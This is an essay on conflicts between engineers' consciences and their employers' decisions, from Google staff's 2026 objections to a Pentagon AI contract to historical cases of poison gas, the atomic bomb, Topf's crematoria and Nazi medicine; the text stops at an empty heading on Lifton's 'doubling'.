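# Engineers' personal ethics and their employers' decisions: weapons, medicine, software and AI

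## When an engineer's judgement and an employer's decision conflict

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use Gemini, its family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees, most of whom worked on Google's AI systems, had signed a letter asking the chief executive to refuse. Management went ahead with the agreement and told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the military (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Some objectors stayed and some resigned.

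Long before AI, employers and governments wanted specialists to do work that the specialists believed was wrong. Chemists faced this conflict over poison gas, physicists over the atomic bomb and doctors over experiments on prisoners, and many of those who had doubts went on working. The conflict is also common in ordinary software jobs. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, 68 of the 181 who answered the question had been asked to contribute to software they considered unethical. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reported on a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half regretted the social impact of some project at their current company, and 74% would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a tool for watching citizens.

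### What an employee owes, and to whom

US law sets out fairly exactly what employees owe their employers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of common-law rules that courts often follow, defines an agent as someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. She must not pass on the principal's confidential information for her own purposes or anyone else's, and must comply with "all lawful instructions".

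An engineer has to obey only lawful orders. If an order is legal but she thinks it wicked, she has to comply or leave. She can always leave, since an agent can renounce the role whatever the contract provides, though she may then owe damages. Legality was also the only firm limit in the Google contract. The contract included a statement that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this placed no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Most of the objectors' worries were about uses that might well be legal.

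US authorities disagree about which employees owe their employer the full duty of loyalty. DeMott (2015), who had drafted the agency rules, set out both positions in *Relationships of Trust and Confidence in the Workplace*. On one view, every employee is an agent and owes fiduciary loyalty, the strict kind that a trustee owes a beneficiary. The other view, which the American Law Institute adopted in its later summary of employment law, limits that duty to employees in a position of trust and confidence. Other employees may owe a lighter duty that courts read into the contract, and the standard example is an employee who comes to hold trade secrets. An engineer working on a new weapon or a leading AI model nearly always holds some, so her duty of confidentiality is probably much the same under either view.

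An agent who resigns still may not use what she learned in confidence, according to a textbook from Saylor Academy, and employers may ask for further promises. Google staff sign a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company, according to *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026). In November 2026 a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the agreement against people who criticised Google after leaving. This statement followed the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, who had publicly criticised its military contracts despite the agreement.

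The duty to the public is less firmly established. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires engineers to hold public safety, health and welfare "paramount", and also to serve employers as "faithful agents or trustees". The Google letter's signatories gave a different basis for the duty, writing that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). By this argument, people who build a system have a duty to warn because they know how it fails and few others do, whether or not they belong to any profession.

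Knowing how a model makes mistakes seems a good basis for an engineer to warn about its use, but a weaker one for deciding whether it should be used, because it does not tell her whether a war is just or how much surveillance a country should accept. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) found that the values of AI developers differ significantly from those of the wider public, so an engineer who follows her conscience may be protecting people from something most of them want. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, justified the classified-network agreements by saying that American leadership in AI is indispensable to national security. Voters can remove the government that made that judgement, but they cannot remove a research engineer. Even so, a government's mandate to buy a weapon does not obviously oblige any particular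 person to build it, and much of the argument about refusal is over whether it does.

### Why salaried engineers have less room

Doctors and lawyers have employers, codes and difficult clients too. But when a doctor in independent practice treats a patient, the person she owes loyalty to is also the person her mistakes would hurt, so her two duties mostly agree. An engineer owes loyalty to a company, while the harm from a bad design falls on strangers who never hired her. (A lawyer's loyalty to a client can also hurt outsiders. The legal profession accepts this openly as a cost of having two sides in court.)

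An independent practitioner can also turn a client away and keep her practice, but an engineer in effect has one client, her employer, and someone else chooses the employer's customers. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) pointed out that companies tend to apply their ethics principles while engineers are building a system, long after a senior manager has agreed to build it for a certain customer or use. By then, an engineer who objects to the customer, which is the objection that matters, is too late and too junior to change the decision.

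*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how its teachers taught students what can happen when an employee objects to a request. The request may change, or the manager may answer that this is the job. Some people then comply, which the teachers thought an entirely reasonable choice for an individual. If the employee persists, the manager may threaten dismissal, which can be enough to make someone with a mortgage or a family comply.

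*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviews with 21 of them. One engineer had to write a feature that rounded off the map coordinates of houses being assessed for flood insurance, and he saw that the rounding would wrongly deny some people cover. He proposed a third possible answer, "maybe", for houses near the boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Others in the study were less free to quit. One interviewee described Indian engineers on US work visas who must find another job within a very short time or leave the country if they lose theirs.

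These conflicts are not unique to engineering. Contractors told Widder and colleagues that they too gave way to clients, because the next contract depended on it. Many doctors now work for hospitals and many lawyers for companies, and the philosopher John Kleinig, in *Challenges for Professional Loyalties*, noted that professionals inside organisations often feel a tension between loyalty to the profession and loyalty to the firm. But an employed doctor still has her licence. The hospital cannot replace her with someone who lacks one, and an order to breach medical standards puts her right to practise at risk, which gives her a reason to refuse that any manager can understand. Training an AI model requires no licence, so the engineers who do it have neither protection.

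### The means of resistance

A licence is legal or professional permission to practise, and the body that grants it can withdraw it for misconduct. A professional code is a professional body's written statement of what its members owe the public, clients and employers. The two often go together, but if a code has no licence attached, the most the body can do is expel a member.

Internal objection means telling managers or colleagues that a project is wrong or unsafe while staying in the job. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon agreement from within the company. He then left and published his account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, in July 2026. Resigning over such an objection is a form of refusal, which means declining any work on moral grounds, whether a task, a job offer, a grant or the whole post.

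A refusal norm is a shared expectation within a profession that its members will not do a certain kind of work. Some firms instead let individual employees opt out. One engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues worked at a company where nobody had to take part in military projects. Such a policy excuses the person who objects but leaves the project to a colleague, whereas under a refusal norm the colleague declines as well.

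Whistleblowing is disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone outside the normal chain of command who can act on it. The Google letter was not whistleblowing, since it went to the chief executive. Journalists use the word more loosely, and Breese applies it to Liguori for speaking out about contracts that the press had already reported. Philosophers disagree about whether whistleblowing needs justifying at all. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks what might make it wrong, and whether it can ever be a duty given how often whistleblowers lose their jobs or go to prison. The philosopher Robert Larmer argues that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer, rejecting the usual view that such loyalty conflicts with serving the public.

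A rationalisation is a reason that makes an act feel acceptable to the person doing it but would not justify the act if examined. The wording of a reason is rarely enough to show whether it is a rationalisation. "I have no choice" is true for some people, but one engineer told Widder and colleagues that people with dependants or medical conditions can also talk themselves into believing it.

### Judging whether an act changed anything

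Judging whether a refusal "worked" means comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without it. The latter must be inferred from evidence such as plans and budgets from before the protest, what rival firms agreed to, and what the decision-makers wrote at the time. The comparison can then yield one of five grades. The software cases in the table all come from Widder and colleagues.

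| Grade | Meaning | A reported case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped | Nobody does the work | A contract worker resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project |
| Delayed | The work happens, but later than it would have | An engineer refused to release a rushed hospital update, and managers stepped back to reassess whether they needed it |
| Continued on changed terms | The work goes ahead in a different form | A researcher steered a project from identifying faces to checking whether two pictures show the same person |
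| Moved to another supplier | Someone else does the work | An engineer turned down a contract and "the company hired someone else" |
| Unaffected | The work goes on as planned | An engineer moved to another project and left the first one running |

These are the engineers' own accounts, and the outcomes are sometimes hard to judge. In the hospital case, the update was at least delayed and may never have gone out. Another interviewee believed that his departure had doomed a project because he was the only competent developer on it. But he also said the team was already struggling to get its models into use, so the project might have failed even if he had stayed.

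An invented case shows the method. A company plans to start scanning faces at a stadium in June. Three of its engineers refuse to work on the system, the company hires replacements, and scanning starts in November. The cameras arrived three months late, so scanning would have started in September even without the refusal. The refusal therefore accounts for two months of the five-month delay, and the grade is "delayed". If the stadium had bought a rival's system instead of waiting, the grade would be "moved to another supplier", even though the engineers' own firm had dropped the work.

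If the city bans face scanning at sports grounds two years later and councillors cite the engineers' protest, that belongs in a separate column for later effects on law or norms. These effects can outweigh everything else, but they depend on many other people's decisions, and if they counted towards the grade, almost any failed protest could be called a success. The grade also doesn't settle whether the act was right, since a person can be right to refuse work that goes ahead anyway, or wrong to stop a weapon that her country needed.

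The same scale applies to companies. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, turned down the "any lawful purpose" terms that Google accepted, and Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that other firms' models would replace Anthropic's on the classified networks. That puts Anthropic's refusal in the grade where the work moves to another supplier. The War Department listed eight suppliers and said it aimed to avoid depending on any one of them. A single refusal to a buyer with that policy will usually fall in the same grade. Turner anticipated a similar objection to his own campaign, that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed limits even if Google had adopted them.

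### What the famous cases leave out

Quiet refusals are less likely to be remembered than public dissent. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Liguori stopped work the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Until then, her refusal would have looked to most people like an absence, and it is on record only because she chose to talk about it. Another engineer told Widder and colleagues that he or she had "pretended to complete the task but didn't", which people are unlikely to admit in an email. Refusals to apply for a job are even harder to detect, because a company cannot count applications it never receives. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches in Canada and the United States, let students answer that they would not apply to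 any company with military contracts.

Public dissent is probably a small part of all dissent by engineers. *ethics & technology trends*, swiss made software's survey of developers, found that about 53% would raise a concern inside the company and about 7% would do so in public. It is unclear whether the known cases therefore overstate or understate how well dissent works. Many quiet refusals presumably changed nothing, in which case the famous ones make resistance look more effective than it is. But quiet successes also mostly go unrecorded. For example, when an engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues reported a problem in a safety simulation for construction cranes, the firm investigated at once and traced it to a data-entry error.

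Hindsight is the other difficulty. Anyone who reads about the engineers who built crematoria for Auschwitz knows what the ovens were for, so every reason those men gave sounds hollow. Choosing cases that ended in atrocity also leaves out engineers who objected to work that turned out to be harmless or useful, and there is no good count of them. The atrocity cases are therefore good evidence of how people come to do terrible work, but a poor basis for estimating how often an uneasy engineer is right. In a contested case, the engineer has to decide before knowing the outcome, sometimes with no prospect of learning it. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that one worry among Google's staff in 2026 was that the military might use their models in dangerous ways that they could neither see nor verify.

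## How scientists and engineers came to build gas, atomic bombs and crematoria

One way to avoid judging such cases with hindsight is to go through them in order and ask, at each step, what the people involved knew and what else they could have done. The chemists who made poison gas in the First World War, the physicists who built the atomic bomb in the Second and the engineers who equipped Auschwitz started for very different reasons. In all three cases, the work continued after the original reason no longer applied.

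### Fritz Haber and German poison gas

In 1914 Fritz Haber was already a famous chemist and ran the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin. He had found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which made cheap fertiliser possible and, during the war, kept Germany supplied with explosives. He volunteered as soon as war broke out, and in a letter to a Swedish colleague he called it an "ethical duty" to defeat Germany's enemies.

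*From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) describes how Haber's institute came to work on gas. The institute began by looking for substitutes for materials the war had made scarce. Two colleagues, Gerhard Just and Otto Sackur, found an engine antifreeze that contained no toluene, which saved about 400 tons of toluene a month for explosives. The group then tried to improve the army's tear-gas shells. In December 1914 a compound they were testing exploded. Sackur was killed and Just lost his right hand. The institute then dropped most of its explosives research and turned to gas within months, though historians cannot tell from the surviving papers exactly how or when.

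A patriotic chemist could easily have felt that he had no moral decision to make until the army wanted something lethal. Erich von Falkenhayn, who headed the army command, had tried a sneezing powder and then tear gas. Both failed, the tear gas because it hardly evaporated in the cold. He then asked for chemicals that would "incapacitate permanently". Haber proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. He would have preferred to fire it in shells, but the army was short of them, so he suggested releasing it from cylinders and letting the wind carry it.

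Haber had good reason to know that this was probably illegal. *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* (Schummer, 2018) explains that the Hague Convention of 1899 banned projectiles meant to spread asphyxiating gases, and the convention of 1907 banned all poison and poisoned weapons. Releasing the gas from cylinders avoided the 1899 ban but still broke the 1907 one. Haber later said that he had never concerned himself with the convention because that was Falkenhayn's responsibility. He almost certainly knew of the moral objection too, since much of the high command openly detested gas at first.

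Haber argued that gas would save lives because a sudden shock would break the stalemate in the trenches and force France and Britain to give in before artillery and machine guns killed millions more. Dunikowska and Turko take this argument seriously in their sympathetic essay *Fritz Haber*, and it deserves that. But the plan would work only if Germany won before the enemy had masks and gas of its own. Haber understood this, yet he and the generals ignored the few people who warned them that the enemy would retaliate quickly.

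Haber also needed colleagues. Otto Hahn, a radiochemist serving as an infantry officer, met him early in 1915 and objected that gas would break the Hague Convention. By July Hahn was monitoring gas attacks on the Eastern Front, according to Distillations' *For the Sake of Science* (2021). Dunikowska and Turko report that the most effective reply to such objections was that the French and British might be working on gas in secret. The suspicion had some basis, because French troops had fired irritant-filled grenades in August 1914, to little effect.

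Haber's offer was also attractive to scientists. Szöllösi-Janze (2017) writes in *The Scientist as Expert* that they readily gave up the boredom of the trenches for the excitement of becoming experts in a new kind of warfare. Joining also raised their status, and the Kaiser promoted Haber from staff sergeant to captain.

At least one physicist, the future Nobel laureate Max Born, refused every offer to join the gas programme and developed radio equipment for aircraft instead. His case suggests that a talented scientist could refuse gas work and still serve. Hermann Staudinger, another future Nobel laureate, criticised the chemists' part in the gas war. TU Bergakademie Freiberg's *A Woman Says No* quotes a memorandum in which he wrote that they had a duty to point out the dangers of modern technology. Albert Einstein, a pacifist, had an office in Haber's institute, but there is no record of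 his criticising Haber's war work. None of these men changed what Germany built or used.

The best-remembered critic is Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, also a chemist. According to the Freiberg account, she called gas a perversion of science and asked him to abandon it, and she shot herself shortly after the first chlorine attack. But much of her public image comes from a 1993 book that Friedrich (2019), in *Haber at 150*, regards as largely literary. It is uncertain how far gas explains her death.

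That first attack came near Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915. German troops opened more than 5,700 cylinders along six kilometres of front and released about 150 tons of chlorine. The cloud reportedly killed about 1,000 men and injured 5,000. It opened a large gap in the line, but the German generals had doubted the weapon and had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap. The British launched their own gas attack five months later.

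By then the argument that gas would bring a quick victory had failed, but Haber did not stop. Once the enemy had gas, Germany needed masks, and then poisons that could get through the enemy's masks. Each side's research gave the other a reason to do more. Defensive research also aided gas attacks, because masks let troops advance over ground that their own side had just poisoned. Haber's institute grew from fewer than 20 employees in 1914 to close to 2,000 in 1918. About 1,000 German scientists eventually worked on gas, most of them in industry.

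Haber objected once, in 1917, when he told General Erich Ludendorff that using mustard gas, which his own institute had helped develop, made sense only if Germany could win within a year. The army used it that July. Germany had still not won by July 1918, when the French began producing mustard gas. Early in 1918 Haber told Hahn that the war was lost, but Hahn carried on with the gas attacks. He had already watched Russian soldiers dying of his gas and tried to help them breathe with German rescue equipment, and he later wrote that he had felt "profoundly ashamed".

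Estimates of the number of soldiers killed by gas range from about 90,000 to about 300,000, though Schummer thinks the figures questionable. Haber never expressed regret. In a 1920 speech, reproduced in the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*, he argued that gas was no crueller than flying metal and killed a smaller share of those it hit. Some Allied officials agreed. The US director of munitions wrote that among troops with masks only 3 or 4 per cent of gas casualties died. This is a fair point about gas compared with shells, but it does not show that gas would shorten the war.

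Friedrich and James call Haber indispensable, and he does seem to have been for the chlorine attack at Ypres. He proposed the weapon, recruited the specialists and persuaded doubtful officers. But Falkenhayn was looking for lethal chemicals before Haber offered him one, and several armies were already experimenting with irritants. If Haber had refused, large-scale gas warfare would probably still have come, but later, and it would have grown more slowly, which would have spared many people.

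### The atomic bomb

In 1938 Hahn, back at his Berlin laboratory, bombarded uranium with neutrons and got barium, which he could not explain. His long-time collaborator Lise Meitner had fled Germany that summer because she was of Jewish birth. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the atom had split and released an enormous amount of energy. Word soon reached England and the United States. By about 1940 physicists on both sides knew that a bomb might be possible, and German physicists had as good a start as anyone.

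Fear of a German bomb was the main reason senior scientists gave for joining the American effort. Einstein abandoned his lifelong pacifism to urge the US government to start work on a bomb. In 1942 the US Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. In 1943 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer opened the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Many of the scientists there saw the bomb as a deterrent, thinking Hitler might not dare use his if the Allies had one too.

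A few people, including Meitner, refused to work on the bomb. Oppenheimer asked Isidor Rabi to be his deputy, but Rabi stayed at a radar laboratory in Massachusetts. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) quotes his explanation: "We could lose it [the war] with insufficient radar." Rabi also disliked bombing, and his wife did not want to move. He was right that radar mattered more to beating Germany, and like Born he kept his career and won a Nobel Prize. But his refusal was only partial, because he visited Los Alamos as a consultant, and Oppenheimer recruited others from the radar laboratory.

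How much people knew about the project depended on where they worked. Groves wanted strict compartmentalisation, with each worker knowing only what their own part required. Oppenheimer and others insisted that science could not be done that way, and they won a good deal of openness within Los Alamos. The physicists there knew they were building a bomb. Most of the project's 120,000 workers were elsewhere and generally knew much less.

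The scientists knew much less about what the government intended to do with the bomb. In March 1944 Groves remarked at a private dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Russians. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, a guest, remembered the remark with shock decades later. Towards the end of 1944 a US intelligence mission called Alsos established that Germany had no chance of getting a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific leader, told an officer on Groves's staff that this was wonderful, because the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they were going to use it. The scientists were building the bomb to deter Hitler, but the people in charge had never treated that purpose as a condition.

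The army did not share the Alsos findings with Los Alamos, but the scientists there came to understand there would be no German bomb. Rotblat left in December 1944, the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds. Germany surrendered in May 1945. "Nobody slowed up a bit," recalled Robert Wilson, who headed the laboratory's experimental physics division and came from a pacifist Quaker background.

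The scientists at Los Alamos kept working after the war in Europe ended partly because the United States was still fighting Japan, and the emergency did not feel over. Oppenheimer also gave them a new reason. Wilson had organised meetings there about what the bomb would mean for civilisation, and Oppenheimer went to most of them. Oppenheimer argued that the work should continue even after Germany's defeat, because the world had to see the weapon to find ways of controlling it. Wilson let himself be persuaded, though he often argued for a demonstration in an uninhabited place.

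It was also hard for anyone at Los Alamos to see that stopping was possible. Rotblat had to ask permission to go, and the security officers, who had a file accusing him of planning to defect to the Soviet Union, let him leave only if he cited family reasons and broke off contact with his colleagues. Wilson said long afterwards that stopping "was not in the air" and that he had not known of anyone who did. His recollections are not quite consistent. In one he says he would have liked to stop and cannot understand why he didn't, but in another he says the thought never occurred to him. Perhaps he had discussed the bomb's future at length without ever connecting it to his own job.

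Pressure to finish probably mattered too. By 1945 the physicists had spent two years on a hard and fascinating problem and were close to solving it. They could continue just by turning up to work, but to leave they had to make a decision, find a reason and get a security officer's approval. Some of the project's scientists tried to prevent the use of the bomb on Japanese cities but failed, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

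### Topf and Sons of Erfurt

J. A. Topf and Sons was a family engineering firm in central Germany, best known for the malting equipment it sold to breweries. Crematorium furnaces, which it began making in 1914, were a small part of its business. The Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance, a museum in the firm's old buildings, describes the company's early history in *A Perfectly Normal Company*.

Kurt Prüfer, the engineer responsible for these furnaces, had kept his job during the Depression only by taking enormous pay cuts. He became a senior engineer in 1935 but never gained the authority to sign contracts. He had also thought about the ethics of his trade, and insisted that cremation must not sink to the level of burning animal carcasses. In line with this view, a 1938 German regulation allowed only one body in a chamber at a time and required the crematorium to keep each person's ashes separate.

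In 1939 the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, asked Topf for ovens after disease had killed many prisoners at Buchenwald, a short drive from the factory. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Topf and Sons*, Prüfer designed a mobile oven with two chambers whose use broke the cremation rules from the start. The firm also supplied plaques and urns, which the camp used to send families ashes scooped up at random. So Prüfer had already abandoned his own professional standard while he could still believe that his ovens were for people who had died of illness.

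He resigned in February 1941. His letter, which the museum prints in *Topf & Sons as Partners of the SS*, is about money and pride. He complained that his salary had fallen from 630 Reichsmarks to 360 and that he had a sick wife to think of. The owners, brothers Ludwig and Ernst Wolfgang Topf, gave him a raise, and he stayed. Hazan, in *When business helped a genocide*, puts the raise at 24 Reichsmarks, plus a single bonus for a new oven design.

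That autumn the SS began planning a huge new camp at Birkenau, next to Auschwitz, at first for Soviet prisoners of war, and Prüfer designed a three-chamber oven for it. The SS then changed the camp's purpose to extermination. By the spring of 1942 Prüfer had learned that the SS was gassing people at Auschwitz. He later visited Birkenau at least a dozen times, often with Karl Schultze, who ran the firm's ventilation department. The museum's *Accessories and Accomplices within the Company* shows that they did more than fill orders. Topf built the ventilation for the gas chambers, and Prüfer suggested heating a gas chamber with waste heat from the ovens, which would have helped the poison evaporate. The SS installed his system, but the equipment overheated and had to be removed.

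In September 1942 Fritz Sander, another Topf engineer, proposed an even more extreme design, a four-storey furnace that would run continuously, with bodies sliding down a series of grates and catching fire from those below. He wrote to the Topf brothers that one had to regard it "purely as a facility for extermination", and that reverence for the dead would have to be abandoned. He wanted a patent quickly, in case other oven makers had the same idea. (The Washington museum credits the patent application to Prüfer, but Sander's letter and later testimony show that the design was his.) The SS was content with the ovens it had and did not take up the idea.

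Ignorance is the easiest of the usual explanations to rule out, at least from 1942 on. The works director, a sales manager, the head of purchasing and Ludwig Topf all handled a memo of a telephone call that used the words "gas cellar". Heinrich Messing, a fitter, worked 35 hours of overtime in one week in March 1943 to install the ventilation. In his report he wrote "undressing room" where the SS used the cover name "morgue". These papers date from the time and were not written for a court, so they are much better evidence than anything the engineers said later.

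Fear does not explain much either. The firm argued with the SS over guarantee terms as one business partner with another, and Prüfer felt free to resign. Because the SS business depended entirely on him, the museum believes the brothers could have ended it without further trouble by letting him go. Fear may have mattered more for Messing, a Communist whom the Nazis had imprisoned in 1933. Avoiding the front is a strong motive, but only a few employees won exemption from military service through the camp work.

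Topf made little money from the camps. Rüdiger Bender, a historian who chairs the museum's support group, told Hazan that camp work brought in about 2% of turnover and that the SS was a notoriously bad payer. The Washington museum reports that 40% of Topf's oven sales went to the SS. Both figures can be right because ovens were a small part of the firm's sales. Together they help explain why Prüfer cared about orders that hardly mattered to the owners. He earned commission on ovens, and the camps were his chance to raise his income and standing.

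Both brothers and Prüfer joined the Nazi Party in April 1933, but Bender doubts that ideology drove them. The brothers employed Communists and people of part-Jewish descent, and protected an accountant of Jewish origin at some risk, though they also used forced labourers and were hardly opponents of the regime. Bender points instead to rivalry between Prüfer and Sander, who disliked each other and were each determined to prove himself the better engineer. Rivalry fits the unrequested designs better than the other explanations I have described, but this explanation is one historian's reading of the archive, and it cannot account for all the managers and clerks who simply processed the orders.

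After the war they all denied responsibility. In April 1945 Ludwig Topf met the works council to agree on a story that the firm had sold the SS ordinary ovens, obeyed orders and prevented epidemics. He killed himself at the end of May, protesting his innocence. His brother moved west, insisted for the rest of his life that others had misused the firm's products, and never stood trial.

The Soviet authorities arrested Prüfer, Sander, Schultze and the works director in March 1946. Sander told his interrogators that he had seen it as his duty as a German engineer to help win the war, just as an aircraft designer would (*The Nuremberg Trials*, Jewish Virtual Library). He died within weeks. Statements made in Soviet custody need some caution, but he may well have meant it, since patriotism was unlikely to please a Soviet interrogator. Prüfer admitted in 1948 that he had known what the ovens were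 for, but said he learned this in 1943. The museum's *Preservation of Evidence* corrects the date to the spring of 1942. A Soviet court sentenced him to 25 years, and he died in captivity in 1952.

### Comparing the three

Haber's case for using gas depended on a quick victory, and many of the Los Alamos physicists had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb. Prüfer said he had thought his ovens were for people who had died naturally. Each of these beliefs turned out to be false or stopped being true during the work, but nearly everyone stayed. No one seems to have said in advance what would make him stop. Haber came closest with his one-year limit on mustard gas, but he addressed it to a general and did not apply it to himself.

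They differed more in what a refusal could have achieved. Born and Rabi had many capable colleagues, so their refusals had little effect on the projects. Prüfer designed every oven that Topf supplied to the camps. If he had left in 1941, the SS would probably have switched to another supplier after some delay, and Sander assumed that it was already talking to other oven makers. A delay might still have mattered, because disposing of bodies was a bottleneck at Auschwitz. But when the ovens could not keep up in 1944, the SS burned corpses in ditches.

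Of the three projects, only the atomic bomb had a strong case for joining. In 1942 a physicist had good reason to think that Germany was working on a bomb and no way to check. If he stayed out and Hitler got one first, the Allies could have lost the war and several cities. If he joined and the fear proved groundless, an elected government would have the weapon. Even Lamperti, who wishes the project had failed, does not see how anyone could have justified staying out in 1940 or 1941. Hahn's reaction to Hiroshima gives this some support. While a prisoner in England, he wrote in his diary that he was glad Germany had been unable to build a bomb, because otherwise it "would have been compelled to use it against England".

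Schummer would reject this argument. He holds that anyone who creates a weapon shares responsibility for every later use of it, and that preventing one particular harm cannot outweigh all those uses. That seems right for a weapon that would not otherwise exist, but less convincing for the atomic bomb. Once physicists everywhere knew about fission, some country was likely to build one, and most of the later danger would have come whether or not a given physicist joined.

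A better objection is that the scientists were naive about who would decide. They were building a bomb to deter Hitler, but the army they built it for had not promised to use it only for that, and they could not have held it to such a promise. That does not make joining wrong in 1942, when the alternative might have been a German monopoly. But by May 1945 that reason had disappeared, and anyone who had joined because of it needed a separate argument for staying, about Japan or about the world after the war. Oppenheimer had such an argument, while Wilson, by his own account, mostly just went on working.

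## How doctors and biologists came to experiment on people and make germ weapons

In Germany doctors murdered their own patients, and in Japan they killed prisoners to study disease. In the Soviet Union doctors and biologists spent nearly two decades on germ weapons that their government had signed a treaty not to make. Doctors ought to have been harder to recruit than the chemists and physicists of the two world wars. Their profession had taught a duty of care for centuries, and they could lose their licences, which should have made it easier to refuse. Germany also had official rules on human experiments before any other country.

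### Medicine under the Nazis

Between 50 and 65% of German physicians had joined the Nazi Party by 1945, a much higher share than in any other academic profession, according to *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023). Part of the reason was that incomes had fallen after army doctors returning from the First World War crowded the profession, and the party promised to push out Jewish physicians, who made up more than 10% of the total. In September 1938 the government revoked the licences of all remaining Jewish doctors. Other doctors did not significantly oppose the persecution, and Nazi physicians often directed it.

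Medical licensing protected nobody in Nazi Germany, because the state that gave the orders also decided who could practise. A 1935 ordinance gave doctors the higher status they had long wanted and redefined their duties in Nazi terms. From 1939 the regime made every medical student take a course in medical ethics, with a textbook that taught that the German people as a whole came before any single patient. Rules from 1931 that required a patient's informed consent to research stayed in force on paper, but no one had the job of enforcing them, and researchers in asylums and camps ignored them.

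Nazi Germany began killing disabled people in 1939. Doctors and midwives had to report disabled children, and a panel of three specialists chose which ones to kill. For adults, asylum directors filled in questionnaires about their patients, and about 40 consultant physicians used the forms to select victims, most of whom they never met. Between January 1940 and August 1941 this programme, later known as Aktion T4, killed at least 70,273 people in gas chambers. No law permitted it, and its only authority was a secret letter from Hitler.

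Czech and colleagues find that no psychiatrist was forced to take part, and that some declined without apparent repercussions. Many family doctors also quietly failed to report patients for compulsory sterilisation, and historians know of no doctor who suffered for it. Many leading psychiatrists wanted the killings, because without "incurable" patients they could concentrate on people they could treat, and their speciality would gain prestige.

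Public protest had some effect. On 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen denounced the murders in a sermon that people copied and passed around, and three weeks later Hitler suspended the transports to the gas chambers. But doctors and nurses went on killing patients in ordinary hospitals by starvation and overdose, eventually murdering as many as 120,000 people. More than 90 of the T4 staff moved to the death camps in occupied Poland. On the scale for judging refusals, the killing counts as work that continued on changed terms, though the pause may have saved some patients.

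In the concentration camps, researchers experimented on prisoners without their consent. The historian Paul Weindling and his colleagues have documented more than 300 experiments on over 27,000 people, in camps, asylums and elsewhere. Some had military aims, such as finding out how long airmen could survive cold or high altitude. Researchers often volunteered for this work. Carl Clauberg, a fertility specialist, asked the SS chief Heinrich Himmler for access to Auschwitz so that he could develop a method of mass sterilisation.

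German doctors who declined to take part in the crimes were rarely punished. Prisoner doctors had the best excuse for obeying, but some of them resisted. The SS forced Ludwik Fleck, a Jewish bacteriologist, to work on a typhus vaccine at Buchenwald. He and other prisoners supplied the Germans with a useless version and gave the real one to fellow inmates. Maximilian Samuel, a Jewish gynaecologist made to operate on women at Auschwitz, removed less tissue than he was ordered to, and the SS probably killed him for it.

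### The Doctors' Trial and the Nuremberg Code

An American court at Nuremberg tried 20 doctors and three administrators between December 1946 and August 1947. The judges acquitted seven, sent nine to prison and sentenced seven to death. The prosecution concentrated on a few camp experiments. It gave less attention to the murdered patients, most of whom were Germans and so arguably outside an American military court's jurisdiction. Forced sterilisation was an awkward subject because many American states allowed it.

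*Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts that several defendants argued that no international law, or even informal statement, distinguished legal from illegal experiments on people. Their lawyers also pointed to wartime American experiments on convicts. Germany's own rules were a good answer to the first argument, but the Allies' medical experts realised during their preparations that there was no international consensus. Andrew Ivy, who represented the American Medical Association, saw that the trial could damage public confidence in medical research everywhere.

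Ivy and another American doctor, Leo Alexander, helped the prosecution supply the missing standard. Alexander sent the prosecutors six conditions for legitimate research, and the judges expanded them to ten in their verdict. These became the Nuremberg Code. Its first and longest point requires the voluntary consent of every subject. In direct reply to men who had blamed their superiors, it also makes everyone who starts, directs or works on the experiment personally responsible for checking that consent, so a junior researcher cannot leave the matter to the professor.

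The Nuremberg Code had less force than its fame suggests. It wasn't known by that name for about 15 years, and Czech and colleagues note that no country formally adopted it as a legal standard. The American Medical Association and the drug industry got the consent rule weakened before the World Medical Association included it in the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. Research without consent remained common, and US government doctors continued the Tuskegee syphilis study until 1972.

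### Lifton's "doubling"

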